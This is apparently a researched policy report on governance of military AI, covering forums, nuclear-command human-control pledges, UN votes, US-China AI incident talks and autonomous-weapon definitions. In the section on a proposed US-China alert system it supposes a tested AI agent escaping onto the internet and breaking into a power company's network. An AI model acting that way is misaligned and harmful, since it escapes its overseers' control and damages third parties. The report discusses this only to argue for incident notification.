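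Separate forums may also leave gaps between them. Suppose a program finds a target, an officer approves it after a five-second look, and a drone attacks. Diplomats in the CCW could say this is outside their subject because a person chose the target. Those discussing other military AI could reply that drone attacks belong in the CCW. A single forum could consider the whole sequence, including whether five seconds is long enough for a real decision.

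On the other hand, having several forums makes it harder for one government to stop all the talks. When the United States suspended work on the Political Declaration, REAIM and the General Assembly's resolutions continued. The forums also offer different participants and expertise. REAIM brings in companies, while the CCW has more than a decade of experience with the law on autonomous weapons. Merging the talks could also delay a treaty on those weapons, because its opponents could insist on settling the much larger subject of military AI first.

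Ong suggests adding major defence conferences to the forums that discuss military AI. She argues that the UN treats AI as something to restrict, which puts off armed forces that want to adopt it quickly. She also argues that defence officials should take part because they write the policies and use the systems. Her example is the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual meeting of defence ministers and officials in Singapore. In May 2026, a year after conversations there about protecting undersea infrastructure such as cables, countries launched an initiative to agree on guiding principles. Like-minded ministries might make similar progress on testing AI. Limits on targeting software would probably be harder to agree on, because armed forces would have to give something up, whereas countries that own cables all want to protect them.

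The UN's talks on cyber security suggest that overlapping processes can still reach agreement. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two groups, a small one favoured by the United States and an open one favoured by Russia. Diplomats worried about duplication, but both groups adopted reports by consensus in 2021. Member states then continued in a single open group, and in 2025 they agreed to replace it with a permanent body. However, the United States took part in those talks, and it is unlikely to join UN talks on military AI under the present administration.

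Just Security favours an open-ended working group on a limited set of subjects, and suggests that a consensus rule might persuade Russia and the United States to engage with it. The same rule has let those two countries weaken the CCW's work on autonomous weapons. The rule would do less damage in a group meant mainly to exchange information, because governments could still share their testing methods or accident reports even if a country blocked the final text. If the group later tried to write limits on the use of AI, its members would have to choose, as in the CCW, between weak rules that the major powers accept and stronger ones that they reject.

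## What have the nuclear powers agreed about AI?

Despite their disputes over military AI, the United States, Russia and China have publicly said that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, as have Britain, France, India and Pakistan. They have not agreed on what that control requires. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, reports no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the principle into practice. American and Chinese officials have also discussed AI more generally, and in September 2026 the United States proposed that the two countries alert each other to dangerous AI incidents.

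### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications is the network of sensors, computers, radio links and people through which a government detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its forces. All five official nuclear powers are considering AI for this network or for systems that feed into it, according to the European Leadership Network (2025), a London think tank. They want to replace ageing equipment and fear falling behind their rivals.

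The process starts with early warning. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars track objects in flight. An AI model might distinguish a missile from a forest fire or a space rocket faster than a human crew could. But no large nuclear attack has ever happened, so developers would have to train the model on tests and simulations.

Intelligence agencies also look for slower signs, such as missile trucks leaving their bases, and combine them to judge whether an enemy is preparing to strike. The Soviet Union tried to do this with a computer model in the early 1980s. Under Operation RYAN, KGB officers abroad had to report possible signs of a Western attack, including lights left on late in government offices. Moscow asked for alarming reports, so some officers sent ones they did not believe, and a more advanced model would have received the same bad information.

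If a warning looks real, a president may have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. Decision-support software could choose which options to display, estimate the deaths from each and recommend one. AI could also route messages around jammed or destroyed links and spot forged orders.

The last step is the launch itself. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders. Once officials switched it on, it checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for lost contact with the high command. If it found both, it could pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch.

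A promise that "a human decides" covers only the choice to launch, and software may already have shaped everything that person knows. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on any given night of a crisis is 1 in 10,000. A warning model detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one in a thousand nights without an attack. Over a million nights, it would detect 99 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is therefore only about 9 per cent, but a president who has heard that the model detects 99 per cent of attacks may think it is almost certain.

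If a second warning system with the same error rates also reported an attack, the chance that the attack was real would rise to about 99 per cent, but only if the two systems make their mistakes independently. If the same model interprets the data from both, the second alarm may barely raise the chance.

Independent sensors helped American officers identify a false alarm in November 1979. Computers at a command centre showed a large Soviet attack because someone had run a training exercise on the live system. The officers checked with the satellite and radar crews, who saw no missiles. If one AI model had produced the satellite, radar and computer reports, the officers would have had no independent report to check the warning against.

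Geiss of UNIDIR made a similar point in October 2026, ABC News reported. He said that AI is entering early warning, information gathering and reconnaissance, and that it is hard to tell "at which point we're actually really losing control".

### What each government has promised

In January 2021, a commission set up by Congress recommended that the United States and other key states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Britain made such a promise in June 2022, and the United States, Britain and France made a joint one that August. The table gives the main wording.

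| Date | Government | Statement | Does it cover the information behind a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June 2022** | Britain | "Human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Unclear |
| **August 2022** | United States, Britain and France | "Human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, where it is "critical" |
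| **October 2022** | United States | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use | Yes, where it is "critical" |
| **November 2024** | United States and China | "The need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| **November 2025** | China | "All relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | No |
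| **Spring 2026** | Russia | "Decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| **May 2026** | United States | A human "in the loop", in all cases, "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |

The joint text of August 2022 goes furthest, because the word "informing" extends it to early warning and intelligence. But the three governments did not publish a list of "critical" actions. A French officer counts as involved whether comparing a computer's warning with raw radar data or watching a screen and pressing "confirm".

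The American phrase "in the loop" is a little more exact, because it requires a person's approval. A person "on the loop" can stop the system but does not have to approve each step. "Human control", the phrase in most of the other statements, could arguably mean either.

American officials then tried to get their rivals to make the same promise. In May 2024, Paul Dean of the State Department said the United States "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. Four months later, China declined to endorse the REAIM document from Seoul, which repeated the wording about "informing and executing" decisions. In November, Xi agreed to the shorter statement with Biden.

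The wording may help explain why China rejected one text and accepted the other. Under the statement with Biden, Chinese software could detect an attack, classify it as real and recommend a response, as long as a person made the decision. China has been expanding its early-warning satellites and radars, so it may have wanted to keep that option. The statement is also not a treaty, and neither leader promised to show the other how his country's system worked.

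China's November 2025 white paper on arms control is broader in one way, because it covers "all relevant weapons systems". It also says that people must take ultimate responsibility. But the passage concerns only the control of weapons, not the warnings or advice that reach Chinese leaders.

Russia made its statement in a national report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The report adds that Russia's approach remains "an absolute constant" despite technological progress. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter on nuclear policy, calls the statement encouraging because the newsletter's author knew of no earlier Russian one like it. The Russian text describes what the government says it already does, and a "decisive" role for people leaves room for machines to do a great deal.

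Russia has been unwilling to turn its practice into a shared rule. In December 2024 it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. In its 2026 report, it also ruled out working on nuclear risk reduction within the group of five official nuclear powers, the forum Depp had suggested after negotiators dropped the nuclear rule from the Political Declaration.

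India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Pakistan supports the principle and endorsed the Seoul text. Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea do not appear to have made similar promises. A 2022 North Korean law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command. The law does not specify whether a machine or officers under standing orders would launch the strike.

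The Trump administration has reaffirmed the American promise at least twice. In October 2025 the United States joined Britain and France in restating their 2022 wording at the UN, and it repeated the promise in its report to the NPT conference in May 2026. The report's wording adds "in all cases" but drops the reference to "all actions critical to" informing the president. It could therefore mean a person at each important step or just one person somewhere in the process, though nothing suggests that officials intended to change the policy.

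This promise to other governments remained when NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 about a month later. The Pentagon is now conducting a "nuclear strategy review" in place of a formal Nuclear Posture Review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). So the October 2022 posture review, which contains the American pledge, is still the latest.

### Why did they reject the same principle at the UN?

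On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, a proposal from Mexico, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that China, India and Pakistan abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* lists the opponents in the earlier committee vote as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina and Burundi.

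The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons" and to explain how they carry out those policies, though they need not reveal anything that would harm national security. It also warns that AI could shorten the time for a response and produce convincing but false information.

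In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the United States, Britain and France jointly explained why they voted against the resolution, saying it did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence they repeated their own promise of human control.

Their complaint has some basis. The resolution mentions that AI could help check disarmament, but not that it could help a crew recognise a false alarm. But that omission is a small reason to reject a principle they support, and they may have objected more to the resolution's scope. Mexico's text covers the whole command system, whereas their promise covers only "critical" actions. The text would also lead other governments to ask how they kept that promise.

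The issue next came up at the NPT conference in New York. The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it and normally adopt their conclusions by consensus. An early draft called for effective human control of nuclear weapons at all times. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that many states supported this and that several wanted a more explicit duty to keep humans in control of decisions to use the weapons.

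The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, removed the passage from the draft he circulated on 21 May. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, noted that only a reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" remained. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, report that Russia had objected to the passage as unnecessary. Its supporters had included Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries.

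Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip for later negotiations. That may be true of Russia, which had described the same principle as its own policy only weeks before. The evidence is weaker for the others, because InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the passage in earlier drafts. But the United States, Britain and France had voted against Mexico's resolution six months earlier, and Russia's objection meant they did not have to decide whether to accept similar wording.

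The passage would not have taken effect even if it had stayed in the draft, because the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure to disputes among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States, and AI was not the main obstacle.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

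Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting and issued no joint statement. The White House said the two sides had discussed AI safety and the Americans had raised China's misuse of the technology. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, which include export controls on advanced chips. The two governments do not appear to have held a second round of talks before Biden left office. The leaders' nuclear statement in November 2024 was the clearest result of their discussions of AI.

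President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and invited him to the White House in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng prepared for the visit in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). He wanted the world's two leading AI powers to be more open with each other.

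China's account was much vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua said the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI" but did not mention a notification system. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted the next day that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the idea. A consultant quoted by ABC News nevertheless called the mechanism an "initial outcome". The firmer result, reported by Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, was an agreement to continue talking about AI safety.

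Xi arrived in the United States on 23 September for the meeting with Trump. On 20 October, ABC News still described the alert system as a proposal. Neither government appears to have published any terms since then or announced that the system is working.

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts the September talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. The two positions can be reconciled. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up, and an alert system would not slow either country. The negotiators also kept chip export controls, the subject of China's complaint in Geneva, out of the discussion.

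An alert could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, an AI agent that an American company was testing might escape onto the internet and break into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials could mistake this for a deliberate attack. A prompt call from Washington might persuade them that it was an accident, especially if it included technical details they could check against their own records.

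The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement in 1971. They agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident that could detonate a nuclear weapon. They also agreed to do so if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement did not require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

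The American proposal would need the same kind of detail about which incidents count, how soon the two governments must report them and who answers the call. Bessent and He are responsible for economic policy, and it is unclear from the public statements whether the system would cover either country's armed forces. A fault in nuclear warning software would be among the most important incidents to report, but also among those a military would least want to reveal.

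Someone must also be willing to answer the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though their ministries already had a telephone link. Lim and Kok identify mistrust as a major obstacle to the new system.

### Why rivals have come closest here

Few presidents would want to give a machine a power they do not share with their own generals, so they give up little by promising human control. The main exception is a government that fears an enemy could destroy its leadership before it could respond. That fear was the reason for Perimeter and probably for North Korea's law.

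The danger is also unusually easy to see, because a country whose computer starts a nuclear war by mistake can expect retaliation. When an autonomous drone attacks the wrong vehicle, by contrast, people on the other side are likely to suffer most. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose account Hatz summarises, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of what makes AI stable or dangerous. The United States, Russia and China already largely share that understanding when it comes to the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

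Nobody outside a government can check whether it keeps the promise. This makes the promise easier to make, because a country doesn't have to let inspectors examine its command system and risk revealing weaknesses to rivals. It also makes the promise less informative, because China would have reason to say that people control its nuclear decisions whether or not they did.

That matters more for the steps before a launch decision than for the decision itself, which neither side gains much by automating. Faster warning could give a president several more minutes or let missile crews move before a strike, so governments have a reason to automate warning even if rivals do not. China's promise to Biden does not cover warning. Only the promises by the United States, Britain and France clearly do, and their scope depends on what those governments mean by "informing" and "critical".

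## Why have the major powers not agreed to more?

The United States, Russia, China and Israel have accepted few limits on military AI mainly because they expect it to give their forces an advantage in war. Disputes over definitions and forums have also slowed the talks, but governments have settled some of them and still have not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Distrust over who writes the rules is a separate obstacle, and it has divided governments even in talks on civilian AI.

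### What armed forces have learned from recent wars

The best-documented lessons come from Ukraine. Drones now carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS. In October 2025 alone, Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities, compared with 222 missiles. But getting one small drone to its target can take a crew of three to six, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to approve the attack. Software that does part of this work lets the same soldiers fly more drones, and it can keep a drone on course when jamming cuts its radio link. Ukrainian forces already use AI routinely to recognise targets and help with navigation.

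It is less certain that anyone has used a fully autonomous drone. CSIS states that no country has fielded a drone that can handle a whole mission alone, but later in the same paper it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Its example is the V2U, an attack drone. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that the V2U could find and choose targets by itself. That report comes from Russia's opponent in the war, and no independent test appears to be public.

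The evidence from Gaza is more disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published claims by six unnamed intelligence officers that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The six also said that officers sometimes approved a name after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and called the figures "baseless in fact", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website.

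Israeli officers had praised the speed of such software before the war. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that another program had produced 100 targets a day during fighting in Gaza in 2021, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year. But a longer list of targets does not show that the strikes achieved more. The military analyst Peter Layton, cited in The Cove, argues that AI favours what it can easily measure and steers officers towards easier targets.

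The role of the Maven Smart System, the American targeting software, in the Iran campaign is better documented than any role AI played in the campaign's February 2026 strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Pearson refers to reports that the strike relied on high-resolution intelligence and real-time analysis of his location, but neither necessarily involves AI.

The Pentagon's later decisions suggest that it was satisfied with the results. In March, during the campaign, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a formal programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. The war also showed a drawback of sending people into combat. When the United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran on 2 April, it used 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to rescue the two crew members. The Pentagon set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million,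 and CSIS puts the 2027 fiscal year request linked to the group at roughly $54 billion. A government that plans to spend that much is unlikely to accept rules that could stop it from using what it buys.

Just Security argues that countries with strong militaries resist new law because they have seen how well AI works on the battlefield. But the CCW's members failed to agree to start treaty negotiations in December 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the wars in Gaza and Iran. AI's success in those wars therefore cannot have caused the opposition, though it has probably strengthened it.

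A government with a strong military may still support a treaty. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a large army, but it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At the Review Conference in November 2026, its delegates said the decision on negotiations "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention", according to Løvold. Pakistan's main rival, India, has a much larger economy and could probably buy more of these weapons. A government has reason to want limits if it expects to lose an arms race, but not if it expects to win or catch up.

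The wars have also made autonomous weapons harder to condemn. Chesterman observes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. Those governments will find it harder to argue that such weapons are wrong in principle.

### How the governments explain their positions

American diplomats object to both the UN's role and new law. In the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), they called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive" and said that AI governance must respect national sovereignty. They also argued that AI would reduce unintentional harm by giving commanders a clearer picture of the battlefield.

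The appeal to sovereignty is weak as a legal argument, because neither a General Assembly resolution on disarmament nor a treaty can bind the United States without its consent. The United States has also applied the argument inconsistently. In explaining its rejection of the 2025 resolution on military AI, it also joined a consensus on cyber security and recognised the new permanent UN body on the subject, though it objected to parts of the group's final report. A more plausible concern is that a UN process on AI could lead to rules that American forces and companies would face pressure to follow.

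The United States has argued against a treaty on autonomous weapons. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Washington submitted a paper on 4 November proposing five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. Washington argued that governments could adopt and update such rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it and those that did not. American officials also said that nobody had established that autonomous weapons were inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy used properly could reduce the risk to civilians.

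The last argument may be right for some weapons. A missile that recognises a school bus and turns away is safer than one that cannot. But governments publish few test results, so outsiders cannot easily judge how often weapons do this. The argument about speed is hard to reconcile with a request for five more years. The CCW group had already taken almost three years to write a set of non-binding elements.

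The United States already opposed a binding treaty under the Biden administration, so the Trump administration's hostility to the UN explains only part of the US position. The change of president led the United States to oppose the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons as well.

Russia maintains that existing law is enough and that any forum must work by consensus. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) explains the country's vote against that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, which Russia said pursued an "unacceptable goal". Russia also voted separately against ten of the resolution's paragraphs.

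At the Review Conference, however, Russia rejected the word "negotiate" even though the text required consensus, which would have let it veto the result. Its insistence on consensus therefore cannot fully explain its refusal. It seems not to want new binding rules from any forum.

China is the only one of the three that supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the ban it proposes is very narrow. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists five characteristics of an "unacceptable" weapon:

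- it carries enough explosive or other force to kill
- no person intervenes or controls it at any point in its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills and injures regardless of the conditions or the target
- it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect

China suggested that states ban weapons that have all five characteristics. Armies seem to have little reason to want such a weapon, because one that attacked regardless of its target would already break the rule of distinction, and one that nobody could stop might attack its owner's troops. Gerald Mako of Cambridge University argues in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that this ban would not cover many weapons now under development, including Chinese ones.

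China also defined a category of "acceptable" weapons, which must always remain under human control and which people must be able to suspend at any time. Each country would choose its own safeguards for these weapons. A drone that attacks only tanks but cannot be called back fits neither category, and China did not explain how states should treat it.

China also supports negotiations only "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states agree on what the weapons are and what the rules should cover. China's *Working paper* (2025) calls the CCW the most appropriate forum and asks for a balance between humanitarian concerns and "legitimate military security needs". This position lets China support a treaty in principle while its armed forces continue to develop autonomous weapons.

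A Chinese commentator gave a franker explanation of why Beijing did not sign the REAIM document in Coruña. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the commentator thought that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs "strategic space" to develop and deploy its own systems, and that the existing framework could entrench Western dominance. These views are unofficial but consistent with China's narrow definition and its reluctance to set a date for negotiations.

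Governments also disagree about existing law. India (2025) voted for that year's General Assembly resolution on military AI but abstained on two paragraphs. It explained that it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict, which it considers a matter for humanitarian law alone. A treaty that repeated the General Assembly's view of existing law would therefore be a new commitment for India. India would still have this objection even if the major powers settled their arguments about autonomous weapons.

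### One drone and four definitions

States have long disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The V2U drone illustrates the problem, if it works as Ukrainian intelligence described. A crew might send one to search ten kilometres of road and attack any military truck it recognises. If jamming cuts the radio link soon after launch, nobody can approve the target or call the drone back.

| Definition | Does it cover this drone? | Reason |
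|---|---|---|
| **US autonomy directive, 2023** | Yes | The crew chose a type of target but not the particular trucks |
| **CCW group, 2026** | Yes | The drone can identify, select and attack a target without an operator |
| **Russian proposal, 2022** | Probably not | The definition leaves out "ordnance", and this drone is itself a munition |
| **China's "unacceptable" weapons, 2022** | No | The drone looks for military trucks and is not known to learn in flight |

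The drone meets three of the five conditions in China's test, because it can kill, acts alone and cannot be stopped, but the ban would still not cover it. Russia's proposal covered unmanned devices that carry out missions without any operator but excluded ordnance, which could leave out most drones that explode on impact. Each government favoured a definition that would exclude many of its own weapons.

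The United States can accept a broad definition because the weapons it covers must be reviewed by senior officials but are not banned. A government that expects a treaty to ban whatever the definition covers has more reason to keep it narrow.

Differences in wording do not always prevent cooperation. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" where the Pentagon's refers to human judgment, but Britain and the United States still fight together. The Cove notes that Australian officers who use an ally's targeting software in practice follow whatever standard the ally built into it. They can accept this because they trust the ally more than they would trust a rival.

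In September 2026 the CCW group, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a working definition. Eleven weeks later the Review Conference still could not agree to start negotiations, which suggests that definitions were not the main obstacle. The definition does remove part of China's stated reason for waiting, so China's position over the next two years will show how much that reason mattered.

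### The same technology for civilians and soldiers

A ban on military AI is more likely than a ban on landmines to affect things civilians need, because much military AI comes from the civilian market. Office workers use Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents, and American planners reportedly used the same general abilities to organise attacks on Iran. According to Ukrainian intelligence, the V2U uses a small Nvidia computer of a type that companies also put in delivery robots and factory cameras. The Ukrainian battle management system Delta began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and now takes in reports civilians send through chatbots.

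Because AI has both civilian and military uses, governments have an economic reason to resist limits on it. A cap on how well a model can recognise objects would affect driverless cars as well as drones. China argued in its 2022 paper that general prohibitions could undermine countries' right to use the technology peacefully. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, whose work Chesterman discusses, is also sceptical of bans on AI techniques, because many techniques have both civilian and military uses or do not correspond neatly to a particular harm.

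But dual use is a much weaker objection to rules about what armed forces do with AI. Requiring an officer to approve each attack would not stop carmakers from using image recognition. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 already takes this approach, banning toxic chemicals as weapons but permitting them for peaceful purposes, such as treating drinking water with chlorine. Dual use does make such rules harder to verify, because an inspector who finds the software still doesn't know how soldiers use it, but it does not explain why governments refuse to commit to the rules at all.

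### Who writes the rules?

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian resolution on the UN's role in civilian AI. The resolution did not cover military uses. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though Russian media reported 42 abstentions. The full General Assembly was due to consider the resolution in December.

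The result is useful evidence because military advantage cannot easily explain it. The text would not have required any country to give up a weapon, yet only 43 per cent of the governments recorded as voting or abstaining supported it. Less than a month earlier, 171 governments had voted for the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI, a far more sensitive subject.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, presented the vote as a choice about power. He said the text had the support of countries that did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to decide their digital future, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a Russian state media report. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and quotes a provision that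 governments should protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

Western governments gave different reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before proper discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. These complaints may be sincere, but Russia's sponsorship probably mattered too, because governments that support Ukraine had little wish to give Russia a diplomatic success.

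Russia and the United States and its allies all accept majority voting more readily when they expect to win. Russia insists on consensus for rules on military AI, but it put its civilian text to a vote that it knew would be divided. On some subjects, the United States and its allies have won large majorities for resolutions that Russia opposed.

Developing countries did not vote as a single bloc. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and writing the rules for it. Zambia abstained because the poorest countries had no guaranteed funding to take part in the UN's next global dialogue on AI. Mexico voted for the Russian text but asked states to respect the existing mandates of that dialogue and the scientific panel.

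Mexico's vote is notable because Mexico also wants strict limits on military AI. It sponsored the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command and joined the proposal for a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons. Like Mexico, many governments in the global south want both rules for weapons and wider access to civilian technology. According to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (Aleshin, 2026), the Russian draft stressed that AI should not be the monopoly of a few states or companies. If Western countries ask these governments to support limits without offering access, Russia and China can make them a better offer.

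### Rivals have reached agreements in worse times

Hostility alone does not prevent arms control. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In May 1972 President Nixon signed limits on long-range missiles and missile defences in Moscow, less than three weeks after ordering the mining of the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Relations between Washington and Beijing in 2026 are no worse than US-Soviet relations were at those times.

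But the 1972 agreements dealt with an unusual weapon. Each superpower could already destroy the other, so another hundred missiles added little to its security and cost a great deal. Only two governments had to agree, and satellites let them count each other's missile silos. Military AI involves dozens of governments and many private companies. Commanders also believe better software could help them win the next battle, which makes limits harder to accept.

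Pearson compares military AI with the talks that led to the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, noting that armed forces are already using AI as it develops and that its development is much less visible than that of nuclear weapons. The use in combat matters most here because officers who argue against a limit can now cite Ukraine or Iran, whereas no general during the Cold War could point to a recent battle that nuclear weapons had won.

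Fear helped bring about agreement in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had shown leaders on both sides how easily they could lose control. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, and points out that the taboo against chemical weapons owes much to the gas attacks of the First World War. AI has not yet caused a disaster that frightened the major powers in the same way. A disaster would not guarantee an agreement, since each government might blame the other side's system and build more of its own.

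States have occasionally acted without one. In 1995 the CCW's members agreed by consensus to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all joined the protocol. Armies could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, so they lost very little that they wanted. China proposed this protocol as the model for its ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which would demand equally little. Russia's objection in November 2026 to the words "prohibitions and restrictions" might now make even that ban difficult to agree on.

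## Which agreements have been proposed, and could compliance be checked?

Proposed agreements on military AI range from a hotline for reporting accidents to a worldwide halt on training more powerful models. Countries could check compliance with the simplest ones by watching each other's ships and aircraft. They could probably also check limits on very large computing projects, though much of the equipment they would need does not exist yet. No known method would reliably show whether a weapon in the field attacks by itself or waits for a person's approval.

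### Notification, markings and testing practice

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre listed many confidence-building measures for military AI in *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021). They argued that even enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither intends.

| Measure | What governments would do | What it could prevent | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notification** | Tell rivals before sending autonomous craft into a disputed area | Surprise encounters | It may reveal plans or capabilities |
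| **Incident hotline** | Call each other when a system misbehaves | Retaliation for an accident | Governments talk least when they trust each other least |
| **Marking** | Show how autonomous a system is with paint, lights or radio signals | Confusion about who or what is in control | A false marking costs almost nothing |
| **Off-limits areas** | Keep autonomous systems out of agreed zones | Clashes in disputed territory or near airliner routes | States may fear weakening their territorial claims |
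| **Exchange of testing practice** | Publish how they test military AI | A rush to field unsafe systems | Rivals may learn to build more reliable weapons |

Markings are hard to make believable. A fighter pilot can prove the plane is armed by tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath, but a navy could paint "remotely controlled" on a boat that attacks by itself. Horowitz and Scharre add that a signal others trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

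The objection to exchanging testing practices is more serious, because openness could help an enemy's weapons work better. That is the greater danger in a war, but in peacetime a rival's faulty drone is probably more dangerous than a reliable one, because it could start a fight nobody ordered. A government may also cut testing short to field a weapon before its rival does, and the rival may then do the same. Openness could slow this down. CNAS suggests that governments publish only their procedures. The United States already does something similar when it promotes legal reviews of weapons without releasing the reviews.

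### When two uncrewed boats meet

Horowitz and Scharre also proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would set rules for encounters involving autonomous craft. One of their models was the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972.

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other and their aircraft made threatening passes. Under the agreement, which limited neither side's fleet, each navy had to keep a safe distance when watching the other, use standard signals and refrain from simulating attacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they also had to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, report incidents through naval attachés and meet every year.

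In 1985, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said the frequency of incidents was "way down". Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer, notes that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War of 1973 without a serious incident (Pedrozo 2012). But Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ones in 1988. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) judges that the agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

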